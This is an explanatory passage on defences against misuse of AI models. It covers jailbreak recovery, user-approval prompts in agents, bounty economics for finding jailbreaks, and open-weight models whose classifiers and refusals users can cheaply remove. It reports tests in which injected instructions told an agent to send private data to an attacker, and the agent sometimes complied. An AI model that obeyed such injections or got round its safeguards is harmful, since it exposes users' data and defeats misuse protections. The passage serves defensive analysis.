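The risk also depends on how long an attacker needs access. Blocking a jailbreak after a few days would interrupt someone who needs help for months, provided they can't easily find another, but it wouldn't stop someone who can get a complete plan in an afternoon and carry it out without further help. Anthropic says it is uncertain how likely the second case is. It left such cases out of its main analysis but believes its safeguards reduce the risk from them too.

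For agents, a developer can sometimes limit the harm from each successful attack instead. ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve certain actions, such as purchases. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The model alone was much less reliable at ignoring malicious instructions. When an injection told it to fetch private data and send it to an attacker, it resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. Asking for approval helps even against an unfamiliar injection, as long as the user reads the request before agreeing.

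Recovery also fails when the defender never learns of the attack. Somebody might find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret or sell it to a few buyers. Anthropic considers this unlikely because many people are looking for jailbreaks to report or publish, and one of them would probably find the same method soon. Peng and colleagues point out that relying on these searchers works best if most of them are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious searchers. It also depends on the reward. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, Anthropic's maximum payment comes to $520 an hour, and a criminal buyer might offer more. Anthropic plans to watch for signs of this and may raise its payments.

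An attacker working in secret is easier to catch if they start with a mild request. Peng and colleagues note that people might use a new jailbreak for trivial purposes, such as getting a model to swear, before anyone tries it on something dangerous. A company that ignores these harmless-looking successes would lose an early warning, and keeping fewer records to protect users' privacy would also leave it with less to search.

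A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to use it. Users can also switch off any separate classifier and cheaply train the model to stop refusing. The same problems would arise if somebody stole a closed model's weights. Davies reported that open-weight models were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones.

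Such a model has to be safe before its release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of its training data so that it never learns the harmful skill. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work without removing useful abilities, but says it is unclear how precise and effective it would be in practice.
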